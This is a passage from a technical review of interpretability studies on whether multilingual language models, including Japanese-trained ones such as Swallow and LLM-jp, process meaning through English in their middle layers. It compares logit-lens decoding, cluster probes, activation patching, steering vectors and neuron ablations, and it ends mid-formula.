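For tasks with a known answer, Bayazit and colleagues used the first-token score from the Llama-2 study. Their main translation test had 16,146 prompts in nine languages, including Chinese but not English or Japanese. Unlike Wendler and colleagues, they did not discard words for sharing a starting token with their English translations, so some of the English they measured for languages such as French and Spanish may come from shared word beginnings.

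They also used ordinary sentences and 882 exam questions, which have no fixed answer to look up. For these, they took hidden states from a window of five token positions in the middle of the prompt. The decoding probes generated short continuations from each intermediate layer, and a language identifier called GlotLID classified the language of each continuation. The cluster-based probe used the same prompts and positions.

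Three of their measures summarise the results:

- **Dominance** is the probability of the most probable language. If a probe gives Turkish 0.5, English 0.3 and French 0.2, dominance is 0.5.
- **Pivot rate** is the share of prompts for which the most probable language is not the language of the task. It counts any other language, not only English.
- **Agreement** is the share of cases in which two probes rank the same language first.

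Probes can disagree even when dominance is high, since one can strongly indicate Turkish while another indicates English just as strongly. Increasing the number of candidate languages from 9 to 21 generally lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, as expected when more wrong answers are possible. The subject of the exam questions made little difference.

### English depends on the probe

On the exam questions, the raw logit lens assigned English much more probability than the tuned lens or the clusters did, and more than the first-token score had on the translation prompts. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that English words remain easy to decode when the method isn't restricted to a list of known answers. The tasks also differ, so the restriction may not fully explain the difference. Some of the logit lens's output was also hard to interpret, but the language identifier still had to assign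 it a language.

The logit lens and the clusters differed most between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers, especially in models with moderate multilingual ability. In Llama 3.1, the logit lens still showed strong English at a depth where the clusters already favoured the prompt's language.

The tuned lens also favoured the prompt's language, but its training biases it towards the language of the model's final output, so this result doesn't independently support the clusters.

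The models also differed from one another. The scores in the table are for exam questions in 44 languages, which Bayazit and colleagues used as a measure of multilingual ability:

| Model | Exam score | Decoded words | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7 | strong English | pivots to English and other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8 | persistent pull towards English | one language dominant in nearly all layers |
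| Aya-23-8B | 40.1 | weaker English than in Llama-2 | temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1 | little English, target language rises earlier | pivots almost entirely to languages other than English |

Some English still appears in the clusters for both Llama-2 and Aya-23. English is less prominent in Apertus than in Llama-2 under both approaches.

The methods differ more on where languages mix. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, the dominance of the most probable cluster fell sharply near the start and recovered in the middle to late layers. In Apertus it stayed low until the late layers, while in OLMo-2 it was high almost throughout. The results of the decoding probes generally changed much later in the network. So a model can mix languages in its early layers without the decoded words showing it.

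Harrasse and colleagues found shared features in the middle layers whatever the proportion of English in training. The separate clusters in OLMo-2 don't contradict this, because clusters can share some features and differ in others. In the Turkish example, the two clusters have the same meaning number and are separate only because their language numbers differ.

### How the readings change during training

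OLMo-2 and Apertus were the only model families in the study whose developers had released copies saved during training. Bayazit and colleagues compared ten copies of each, saved after about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, on sentences in 21 languages, including Japanese.

In OLMo-2, the clusters were already distinct in the earliest copy, but the decoded words took roughly the first 20–30% of this period to settle on one language. Confident pivots, in which a language other than the prompt's had a probability of at least 0.6, remained rare for the clusters but were moderately common for the decoded words and slowly increased. Bayazit and colleagues attribute this to OLMo-2's mostly English training, during which the model learns early to keep languages apart while its output step remains biased toward English.

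Apertus changed more abruptly. Dominance rose sharply under both probes between about 20% and 40% of the period, and reached about 0.9 in the last quarter of the layers. The copies are about 420 billion tokens apart, so the change could have happened faster or more slowly than it appears in the curves.

More training made the probes more confident, but agreement between them stayed low throughout in both models, especially in Apertus. English is probably not the main reason for the low agreement in Apertus, because neither probe gave it much weight on the exam questions. On those questions, the clusters sometimes gave more weight to a third language than to the prompt's own. The 21 languages include close relatives such as Spanish, Portuguese and Galician, and confusing two of these would count as a disagreement just as much as confusing Japanese with English.

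Most of the changes during training happened in the last quarter of the layers. This fits the idea that a model's middle layers settle early and that Swallow therefore kept much of Llama-2's English. Unlike Swallow, though, neither OLMo-2 nor Apertus switched to a new language partway through training. The Japanese models also differ in how long they were trained. LLM-jp-v2.0 saw 255 billion tokens in total, only slightly more than the earliest copies in this comparison, while Llama-2, on which Swallow was built, saw two trillion. Some of the contrast between the two Japanese models could come from the length of training and not from its languages.

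Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, mattered much less. Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to increase the amount of English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than the original training text. But the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model gave broadly similar readings. Logit-lens results for a base model may therefore be a fair guide to its instruction-tuned version, at least in the model families they tested.

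### A newer lens also shows English

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested another correction to the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their Jacobian lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix before normalisation and unembedding:

JacobianLensⱼ(h) = softmax( U · Norm( Jⱼh ) )

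Jⱼ measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer j affects the final hidden state at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. If Jⱼ leaves the hidden state unchanged, the result is the ordinary logit lens. Like the tuned lens, this method allows for differences between layers, but it is not trained to match the model's output.

In one example, the model is asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small") and answers 大 ("big"). In the intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens shows the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. The logit lens's failure to allow for changes between layers therefore doesn't fully explain the English reading. But the example doesn't settle the disagreement with the clusters, because the Jacobian lens, like the logit lens, decodes words through the unembedding.

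Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on several sets of prompts, one of them multilingual. Each prompt required an unstated intermediate step, such as "big" in the Chinese example, and they checked how high each lens ranked the expected word. The Jacobian lens did best on every set and beat the logit lens by a substantial margin on the multilingual one. The tuned lens did worst overall. It tended to show the model's final answer instead, although words such as "big" sometimes appeared lower in its ranking. This supports Wendler and colleagues' decision not to use it.

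The comparison shows which lens is better at recovering an expected word. It is less useful for deciding whether the latent language is English, because the researchers had to choose in advance which word counted as the intermediate step. They also changed the hidden states to test whether the English word affects the answer.

### What this means for the Japanese models

Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which probe, if any, best reflects the model's computation, because there is no known correct answer to check against. They did not intervene on hidden states, which might have helped them decide. They report using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while most of the Japanese results come from models with 13 billion. Japanese appears only in their sentence data, and all 12 models in the appendix are either English-centric or broadly multilingual.

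The comparison between Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp is more reliable than a claim about any one of them, because Zhong and colleagues used the same lens and the same words for all three. If the lens exaggerates English by a similar amount in each model, LLM-jp still shows less English than Llama-2. Llama-2 and Apertus also stayed in the same order when Bayazit and colleagues changed the probe, which gives some support to comparisons of this kind.

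But the bias may not be the same in every model. Llama-2 learned its unembedding matrix mostly from English text, while LLM-jp learned its own from a balanced mix. If the preference for English lies partly in that matrix, some of the difference between the models comes from their output step rather than their middle layers. Correcting for this would probably not remove the large contrast between Llama-2 and LLM-jp. The result for Swallow is less certain, because it shows both languages and a modest correction could put Japanese ahead of English.

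Absolute statements such as "Llama-2 processes Japanese in English" are harder to defend. Clustering might well classify Llama-2's hidden states as Japanese when the prompt is Japanese. That wouldn't refute the logit-lens result, but the result would then show only which words are easiest to decode.

The missing test would be fairly easy to run. Bayazit and colleagues have published their code, fitted their clusters on at most 100 prompts per language, and needed one to six hours on a single GPU for each run. Their sentence data already includes Japanese, English, Chinese and French. Someone could fit clusters for these four languages in Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp, then check where the hidden states fall when LLM-jp translates from French into Chinese.

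A cluster-based probe doesn't score individual words, so a Japanese answer couldn't gain probability just because it starts with the same character as the Chinese one. The clusters for the two languages might still overlap because both use Chinese characters. Clusters fitted on full sentences also might not work for prompts made of word pairs.

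## Does the model compute in the latent language or only resemble it?

Experiments that change a model's hidden states suggest that models can use a meaning regardless of which language it came from, and that they store the output language largely separately from meaning. English seems to have an advantage, because topics taken from English text steer a model's output better than the same topics taken from other languages. But these experiments don't show that a model needs the English word, and very few involve Japanese-specific models.

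Decoding alone can't show whether the model computes in the latent language. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's hidden state and may return "flower". The next layers apply their own weights to that state, and their output may or may not depend on the part that the lens decodes as "flower".

Researchers test this by seeing what the model writes when they replace the hidden state with one from another run, add a vector to it, or switch off some of the neurons that produce it.

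### Swapping languages and concepts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used replacement, also called activation patching, in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They ran Llama-2 on two prompts, copied a hidden state from the first run (the donor) into the same layer of the second, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

In their main example, the donor prompt asks for the Italian translation of a German word, such as "Buch" ("book"). The receiving prompt asks for the Chinese translation of a French word, such as "citron" ("lemon"). Because the prompts differ in both concept and output language, the model's answer shows which of these the copied hidden state contained. The researchers copied the state at the last position, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. They used the smallest Llama-2, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31.

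| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer | Concept comes from | Output language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | receiving prompt | receiving prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | receiving prompt | donor |
| 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | donor | donor |

"Limone" is the most informative result because it isn't the correct answer to either prompt. At layer 12, the donor's hidden state already specifies Italian but not yet the word to translate. The later layers therefore take "lemon" from the receiving prompt through attention, and the model writes it in Italian. A few layers later, the donor's state also contains the concept, so the answer becomes "libro".

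Before layer 12, the last position seems to contain nothing specific to the translation. Dumas and colleagues checked this with donor prompts that paired random words in random languages. Copying hidden states from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not reduce accuracy.

In Llama-2, the logit lens begins to decode English words around the middle of the model, about layer 16 in this version. The patching result indicates that the hidden state already specifies the output language by then. So it seems unlikely that the model works in English simply because the output language isn't yet determined. This fits Wendler and colleagues' suggestion that the middle layers store the output language in a part of the hidden state that the lens doesn't show.

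Language and concept were harder to separate in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, where the peak for answers like "limone" was smaller. The order in which the two enter may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual questions that found the reverse, with the concept entering first.

### Averaging a concept over several languages

The swaps are compatible with two explanations. The model might have one concept of a book that it can express in any language. Or it might represent the concept differently in German and in French, and have learned a separate translation from each input language into each output language.

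On the first account, the hidden state for a word is the sum of a concept part c and a language part ℓ:

h(book in language L) = c(book) + ℓ(L)

Averaging the hidden states for "book" in five languages then gives:

average = c(book) + (ℓ(L₁) + … + ℓ(L₅)) ÷ 5

Averaging leaves the concept part unchanged and mixes only the language parts, so the model should still be able to translate the average. If the model represented the concept differently in each language, the average would mix five representations into one that the model had not learned to translate, and the right answer should become less probable.

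To test this, Dumas and colleagues copied hidden states at a different position, the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the state at a chosen layer and all later ones, because information about the word reaches the prompt's last position over several layers. With one donor prompt, the model expressed the donor's concept in the receiving prompt's language, for example "book" in Chinese. This worked when copying started at any layer from 0 to 15.

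They then averaged five donors, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The correct Chinese answer became more probable than with one donor. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words did not help, so the improvement came from using several languages. The researchers compare it to a majority vote, in which a poor representation of a word in one language matters less when four other languages are included. They found the same improvement in the largest Llama-2 model and in Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Aya-23.

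Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the Chinese word itself may have contributed to the improvement. In another experiment, without this overlap, the researchers averaged hidden states from dictionary-style prompts in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish, then had Llama-2 define the concept in French. Across their definition tests, definitions from averaged states were about as close to the reference definitions as those from ordinary prompts, or closer.

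The averaging result is strong evidence against a separate concept for each input language, but it doesn't show that the shared concept is language-neutral. An English pivot could produce the same result. If the early layers turned "Buch", "libro" and the other words into something close to English "book", all five hidden states would share an English-like part, and averaging would preserve that part just as well as a neutral concept.

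The test words also name simple things that are easy to picture. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A model might represent such concepts differently, including Japanese ones with no close English equivalent.

### Are English vectors better at steering?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the shared space is closer to English than to other languages, and that this affects what models write. Their main evidence comes from steering, which adds a vector v to the hidden state at one layer:

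h ← h + γv

The number γ sets the strength. The vector for a topic is the average hidden state for sentences about that topic minus the average for a contrasting set. For instance, a vector for "good" can be the average for sentences with "good" minus the average for sentences with "bad". A second vector was used to push the output towards a chosen language.

When a model has to write a Dutch sentence about animals, the topic vector can come from Dutch or English sentences. The researchers compared such choices for 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, using Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8x22B and Aya-23-35B. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and did not become repetitive or incoherent.

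English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal concept space, vectors from all languages should work equally well. The advantage of English may be modest, however. They report the success rates only in a chart and cite another study in which English vectors did about as well as target-language ones or slightly better.

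English vectors could also work better because they are more accurate. In Llama-3.1-70B, the test words took an average of 1.39 tokens in English and 2.12 in German, and the model had seen far more English in training. If each vector is a language-neutral concept plus some error, and the error is smaller for English, then English vectors will work better even without any English-centred computation.

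One could test this by averaging the vectors from Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, much as Dumas and colleagues averaged hidden states. If accuracy is the explanation, the average should do about as well as the English vector, because the errors should partly cancel. If the average still did clearly worse, the later layers would seem to respond to something specific to English.

The vectors themselves were fairly similar across languages, with a cosine of about 0.8. To see what that means, suppose each vector consists of a shared part s and a language-specific part a, that the language-specific parts all have the same length, and that all the parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine between the vectors for two languages is then:

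cosine = |s|² ÷ (|s|² + |a|²)

A value of 0.8 means the shared part makes up four-fifths of the squared length. The remaining fifth could be a marker of the language, a real difference in meaning, or error. At least some of it seems to be a language marker, because adding a language vector made the topic vectors more similar.

### How many words pass through English?

Schut and colleagues also applied the logit lens to sentences that the models generated. For each word, GPT-4o looked for an English equivalent among the words decoded from the hidden states. These are the shares for Mandarin:

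| Model | Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the hidden states |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Aya-23, trained for 23 languages, has the lowest share. The type of word also matters. When Llama-3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed English words for "eau" ("water"), "lac" ("lake") and "soleil" ("sun"), but not for grammatical words such as "du" and "le". Most studies of latent language use nouns, so they may overstate how much English appears in ordinary text.

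The researchers describe these words as "routed" through English, but the measurement only shows that an English equivalent was decodable, not that the model needed it to produce the Mandarin word. The criterion is also generous, since close synonyms count. In an example from the instructions to GPT-4o, "how" is a match for the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). If the list of decoded words is long enough, some matches will occur by chance, so it would help to know how often an unrelated word has a match in the list.

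### Can both findings be right?

Dumas and colleagues tested whether a meaning has to come from a particular language, while Schut and colleagues tested whether it works better when it comes from English. The answer can be no to the first question and yes to the second if the shared concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. A meaning from any language would then be usable, but one from English would usually work best. The concept-space proposal already allowed for this bias toward English.

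Another of Schut and colleagues' experiments fits this combined view. They asked the same question about a capital city in two languages and mixed the hidden states in varying proportions. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for each language alone, so the mixture preserved the fact. But when one of the languages was English, the models tended to answer in English.

Schut and colleagues suggest other ways to reconcile the results. A model may encode a concept in a form it doesn't use when generating text. The tasks also differ, because a word translation has one right answer while an open-ended sentence can continue in many ways.

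A more direct experiment would erase the part of the hidden state that lines up with "flower" and check whether Llama-2 still writes 花. Even this result would be hard to interpret, because if the concept of a flower points partly in the same direction as the English word, erasing that direction would damage the concept too. A drop in the probability of 花 could then mean that the model uses the English word or that it uses a concept resembling the word, and for a single word these may not be fully separate possibilities.

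Neither study tested Swallow or LLM-jp. If the amount of training text in a language determines how well its steering vectors work, Japanese vectors should work about as well as English ones in LLM-jp.

### The shift vector in Swallow

The preprint by Zhong and colleagues includes a small experiment on how Swallow gets from English to Japanese. They chose 30 pairs of English and Japanese words with the same meaning, each a single token in Swallow's vocabulary, and used them in translation prompts. For each word they subtracted the hidden state at layer 26, where English words usually rank first, from the one at layer 40, the last. They then averaged the differences:

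s = average of [ h(40) − h(26) ]

When Zhong and colleagues added this shift to a layer-26 hidden state, the top decoded tokens changed from English to Japanese. The largest changes were in a few of the 5,120 dimensions. They infer that these dimensions represent the language, while meaning is spread over many dimensions that the languages share.

Rearranging the sum shows why the result is weaker evidence than it may seem. For a word w:

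h_w(26) + s = average h(40) + [ h_w(26) − average h(26) ]

The first term is the average final state of a model that is about to write a Japanese word, so it will favour Japanese tokens whatever the starting word. Only the bracket, which is this word's difference from the average at layer 26, can help to select the right Japanese word. Getting the right word would therefore be more informative than getting any Japanese word, but the preprint doesn't report how often the right word was produced or whether the method worked for words outside the 30.

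The shift also includes everything else that changes between the two layers. By layer 40, the model may have dropped information about the context and arranged the rest for the unembedding. The dimensions that change most in Swallow might change just as much when the answer is in English.

The missing control is the same calculation for prompts with English answers. Subtracting the English shift from the Japanese one would remove the changes that occur regardless of the output language. If the same few dimensions still stood out, the case for calling them language dimensions would be much stronger.

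Even with this control, the experiment wouldn't show what Swallow does with its intermediate English. The researchers decoded the shifted hidden state directly, as an approximation of layer 40, so layers 27 to 40 never processed it. To test causation, they would have to add the shift at layer 26 and run the remaining layers.

### When does the output language take effect?

Qian and Scherrer avoided this problem by comparing hidden states from the same layer and running the remaining layers after each change. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. Then they copied the last-position hidden state from the good translation into the bad one, one layer at a time.

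An improvement could come from the content of the sentence or from a general signal, such as which language to write. To separate these, they compared four changes:

- copying the hidden state for the same sentence,
- copying the hidden state for a different sentence,
- copying the average over all the good translations,
- adding the average difference between the good and bad translations at that layer.

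Only the first contains the content of the sentence at hand. The last is a steering vector like the Swallow shift, but both of its averages come from the same layer, which largely removes the changes between layers that complicate the Swallow result.

The first experiments used six pairs of translation directions in which the good translation was into English. All four changes suddenly switched the output to English at layer 16 of Gemma 3. Copying the same sentence's state improved the match with the English reference, on a scale from 0 to 100, by about 8 points at layer 15 and 28.5 points at layer 16. Copying a different sentence's state worked equally well, so the signal for English does not depend on what the sentence says.

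The content of the copied hidden state began to affect the output one layer later. In pairs of translations into the same language, copying from the same sentence at layer 17 improved the score by 1.8 points, while copying from a different sentence reduced it by 2.4. On a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the matching hidden state rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the wrong hidden state, it reached only 26%, about chance for four options.

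All three models showed the same order:

| Model | Layers | English output | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column comes from pairs of closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, where copying a hidden state rarely changed the output language. In Gemma 3, the highest rate was 12% for Nynorsk and Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian, compared with 68% to 94% when the new language was English.

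Qian and Scherrer call the early signal a default for English. But the prompts for the six good translations explicitly instructed the model to write English, so the copied state may have contained that instruction. The result still shows that an instruction to write English takes effect earlier than one to write most other languages. The evidence for a default would be stronger if copying a layer-16 state from a translation into another language, such as Chinese, also produced English.

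The order also seems to conflict with what Dumas and colleagues found, since they could switch Llama-2 to Italian before the concept arrived. But Qian and Scherrer found that widely used languages in Latin script behave much like English and take effect early, and Italian may belong to that group. Japanese uses other scripts, so its signal might arrive later, but we can't tell from either result where this happens in Swallow or LLM-jp.

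### A language signal that has no effect

Qian and Scherrer then looked for these signals with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as text in one language.

In Gemma 3, 50 features captured 91% to 95% of the difference between closely related languages at layers 24 and 25, but changing the relevant features at the last position did not change the output language. The early English signal was hard to describe with features, but intervening on it in other ways could change the output language. Copying a full matching state, copying the average or adding the average difference put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, while changing selected features left that share at 0% to 5%.

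The problem with decoding shows up at layer 24, where the hidden state clearly distinguishes Swedish from Nynorsk, but changing that distinction has almost no effect on what the model writes. The information that controls the choice may be at other positions in the prompt or spread over several layers, so a failed intervention at one position doesn't rule out that the model uses the signal elsewhere.

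### Neurons that move hidden states between languages

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* proposes that particular neurons move hidden states into the shared space and back out again. A neuron here is one element of a layer's feed-forward block, and the block's output is a sum over all of them:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

Each neuron i has a vector vᵢ that is fixed after training, and αᵢ is how active the neuron is for the current input. An active neuron pushes the hidden state in the direction of vᵢ.

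Tezuka and Inoue scored each neuron by whether this push, on its own, brought the hidden state closer to a target point. The target was the centre of the shared space in layers 1 to 20, and the centre of the given language's hidden states in layers 21 to 32. They then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons from the earlier layers, only 0.2% of all neurons in Llama 3 8B. Afterwards, the model's hidden states for a sentence and its translation were hardly more alike than those for two unrelated sentences, especially when the language was Japanese or Korean.

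Switching off these neurons also affected answers to factual questions. The scores below measure overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match, and cover only questions on which the model originally scored above 0.5.

| Llama 3 8B | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change with 1,000 transfer neurons off | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
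| Change with 1,000 random neurons off | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The transfer neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but it is unclear whether they mainly move hidden states into the shared space. In the early layers, the hidden states for Dutch and Italian are already close to those for English, while those for Japanese and Korean are much further away. If moving them were the neurons' main role, switching the neurons off should have reduced performance most in Japanese and Korean, but performance fell least there. Perhaps the transfer for Japanese involves many more neurons than the 1,000 switched off, or the neurons found for Dutch and Italian also do more general work. Switching off the Dutch set and asking the same questions in English would help distinguish these explanations.

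The experiment also can't show that the shared space is English, because Tezuka and Inoue built that assumption into its design. They define the centre of the shared space as the average of the hidden states for English and the other language, so a neuron that moves Japanese hidden states towards English tends to score well.

The later-layer neurons, which push towards the output language, are mostly in the final layer. Those for Japanese were among the most language-specific. Activity in the top 100 had a correlation ratio of 0.40 with whether the input was Japanese (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.16 for the neurons that move Japanese into the shared space. So the model seems to use more specialised parts to produce Japanese than to bring it into the shared space.

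### Shared features in an English–Japanese model

Apart from the Swallow test, the interventions described so far use English-centric or broadly multilingual models. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) provide observational evidence on LLM-jp in *How LLMs Learn*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of LLM-jp-3-1.8B, a small relative of the 13-billion-parameter model that Zhong and colleagues tested.

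This model's training corpus contains 950 billion tokens of English and 592 billion of Japanese, whereas Zhong and colleagues list nearly equal shares for the larger model. The developers may have repeated some of the Japanese text during training, which would bring the two amounts closer.

Inaba and colleagues compared six copies of the model, saved between training step 10 and the final step, 988,240. For each copy, they trained a new autoencoder with 32,768 features and collected up to 50 texts that activated each feature most strongly. They classified a feature as English or Japanese if at least 90% of its texts were in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

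Most features were mixed at first, but only because they responded to apparently random fragments. By the middle of training, more features responded to only one language. At step 10,000, for instance, one feature responded to 設備 ("equipment") and another to the English word "known". Mixed features then became more common again, but now they had recognisable meanings. In the final model, one feature responds to definitions of terms in both languages, and another to descriptions of a substance's colour, smell or state.

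The model thus seems to learn each language separately before it connects them. Inaba and colleagues did not change any features, so their study doesn't show whether the model uses the shared features to answer. It does suggest that the logit lens can show mostly Japanese in a model that still represents some meanings in a form common to Japanese and English.

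## Does the latent language change what the model answers?

When a Japanese question refers to "our country", Llama-2 sometimes answers for the United States, while Swallow and LLM-jp answer for Japan. Training on Japanese text gave Swallow and LLM-jp both more Japanese in their middle layers and more information about Japan, so either could explain the difference. Only a few experiments come close to separating these causes, and they use other models. They suggest that a signal for the right country can change an answer without any obvious change of language. Leaning towards English can even help on questions that have the same answer in every country.

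### Whose country is "our country"?

Zhong and colleagues gave three models the Japanese prompt 本国の公用語は_です ("The official language of our country is _"). In Llama-2, tokens for "English" appear first, from layer 20 onwards. Japanese becomes a candidate in later layers, but the model's final answer is 英語 ("English"). In Swallow and LLM-jp-3, the correct answer, 日本語 ("Japanese"), appears much earlier.

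One question in the 2024 preprint explicitly names Japan and concerns the month when the new school term starts there, which is April. Llama-2's middle layers give a higher probability to "September" or "nine", matching the usual start in the United States, and April appears only in the later layers. September never appears in LLM-jp's layers. A few other numbers appear in its early layers, and Zhong and colleagues attribute them to the disorder before any answer has formed.

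The American fact reached the output in the first example but not in the second. One likely reason is that the second prompt names Japan. In the first, the only clue to the country is the prompt's language, which Llama-2 didn't use. The wording may also have contributed, since 我が国 is the more usual Japanese for "our country" and 本国 often means a person's home country as seen from abroad.

The examples also show that American facts can appear without English words. Swallow briefly gave the wrong month too, at layer 36 of 40, but as the character 九 ("nine") rather than an English word. Llama-2's 英語 also expresses an American fact in Japanese characters.

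### Two reference answers

To go beyond single examples, Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, and used them in two steps:

1. They asked about each country by name in its own language, for instance about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese. The model's two answers became the references.
2. They replaced the country's name with "our country" and asked again in Japanese. With the logit lens, they tracked the probability of both references at each layer.

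Llama-2 favoured the American reference through most of the middle layers, and the Japanese one caught up only near the final layer. Swallow and LLM-jp-3 favoured the Japanese reference from earlier layers on. When asked about "our country" in English, all three models favoured the American reference. Models built for Chinese, French and Arabic showed similar trends in those languages.

This design saves the work of compiling correct answers, but it also turns a model's mistakes into references. A bigger problem is that the two references differ in both country and language. For the question about the official language, there are four possible words, and the researchers tracked only two of them:

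| | American fact | Japanese fact |
|---|---|---|
| In English | "English" (tracked) | "Japanese" |
| In Japanese | 英語 | 日本語 (tracked) |

If Llama-2's middle layers represented the right fact in English, they would decode to "Japanese", which neither curve counts. The American lead could therefore come partly from the shortage of Japanese words in those layers, which the cloze task had shown. Neither curve counts 英語, the answer Llama-2 actually gave, either. Tracking all four words would show whether the country or the language changes first.

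Even with all four curves, the comparison between models would still be only a correlation. Swallow's additional Japanese training text contains many facts about Japan, and when its writers say "our country" they nearly always mean Japan. A model could learn from this to answer 日本語 regardless of which language its middle layers favoured.

To remove part of the difference in knowledge between the models, one could keep only the questions that every model answers correctly when the prompt names Japan, then compare the answers to the "our country" versions. Any remaining difference would reflect which country a model assumes rather than what it has learned. To test the latent language itself, one could push LLM-jp's middle layers towards English during a Japanese prompt and see whether its answer for the highest mountain in "our country" changes from Mount Fuji to an American mountain. These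 tests would also need more than the current 49 questions, which Zhong and colleagues call a relatively small sample.

### When the model has the fact but doesn't use it

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) studied this difference between having a fact and using it. In one example, GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. Pumpkins are usually green in Japan, but the model answered "orange", and it answered "green" only when the Japanese question specified pumpkins in Japan.

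The study's main test used questions with two options, one American and one from a country where people speak the language of the prompt. It covered Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with English for comparison. Gemma 2 9B chose the local option 35 percentage points more often when the prompt was in English and named the country, as in "I live in Russia", than when it was in the local language and named no country. For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 37 points. Larger versions of the two models had smaller gaps, of 22 and 20 points. Placing a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a city, also greatly reduced the gap. The models had evidently learned many of the facts, but the language of the prompt was not a strong enough cue to the country.

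English was also a weak sign of an American answer. Gemma 2 9B chose the American option only 60% of the time when an English prompt named no country, and 90% of the time when the prompt named the United States. This suggests that working in English is not enough to produce American answers.

Veselovsky and colleagues then copied hidden states in Gemma 2 9B from translated prompts into the English versions of the same questions. Copying from the middle layers made the local answer more probable, with the effect rising at layer 23 and fading by layer 30. Copying from prompts that named the country into versions that didn't name it had a stronger effect at the same layers. So the language of a prompt gives the model some information about the country, but less than the country's name does.

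They also made a steering vector from the difference between prompts that named a country and prompts that did not. Adding this vector at a single layer changed the answers to prompts that did not name a country. The table shows the share of local answers:

| Country | No steering | Vector from English prompts | Vector from translated prompts | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 66% | 78% | 88% |
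| France | 60% | 64% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 78% | 74% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 70% | 91% |

The vector behind the second column of percentages comes from two sets of English prompts, so the subtraction should largely cancel whatever marks the language and leave whatever marks the country. It still moved Gemma's answers towards Russia by 23 points. This suggests that a model can represent the country at least partly separately from the language, and that an answer can become local even when the latent language is not the local one. The second conclusion is tentative because the researchers did not use the logit lens to check which language appeared in the steered layers.

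Such a vector might also just encode "not American", because the other option was always American. Veselovsky and colleagues repeated the test with options from several countries and saw a similar improvement, at least for a vector averaged over several cultures.

A model can also rely too much on the language of the prompt. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) describes a model that answers Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish, even though it has been told that the user is British. Resck et al. decoded intermediate layers of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models and found that the answers moved towards the culture of the prompt's language as the hidden states settled. Llama-2's answer changed from September to April in a similar way, but that prompt was about Japan and the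 change was correct.

Resck and colleagues reduced the problem by training each model to give the answer it already gave in the most languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, agreement across eight languages rose from 0.41 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Japanese was not one of the eight, but the problem matters for Japanese models too. A model that treats everyone who writes in Japanese as Japanese will serve most of them well, but it will serve foreign residents less well.

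### Does a steady latent language improve accuracy?

The culture questions concern which language appears in the middle layers. Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, instead tested whether a model benefits from keeping the same latent language from layer to layer. They expected disrupting this consistency to lower accuracy.

They first decode each layer in the second half of the model with the logit lens and run a language identifier on the tokens. They then calculate a score for each candidate language v, which here means English, Japanese or Chinese:

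Score(v) = Σ wⱼ · KLⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ, summed over every step from layer j to j + 1 after which v is not the leading language

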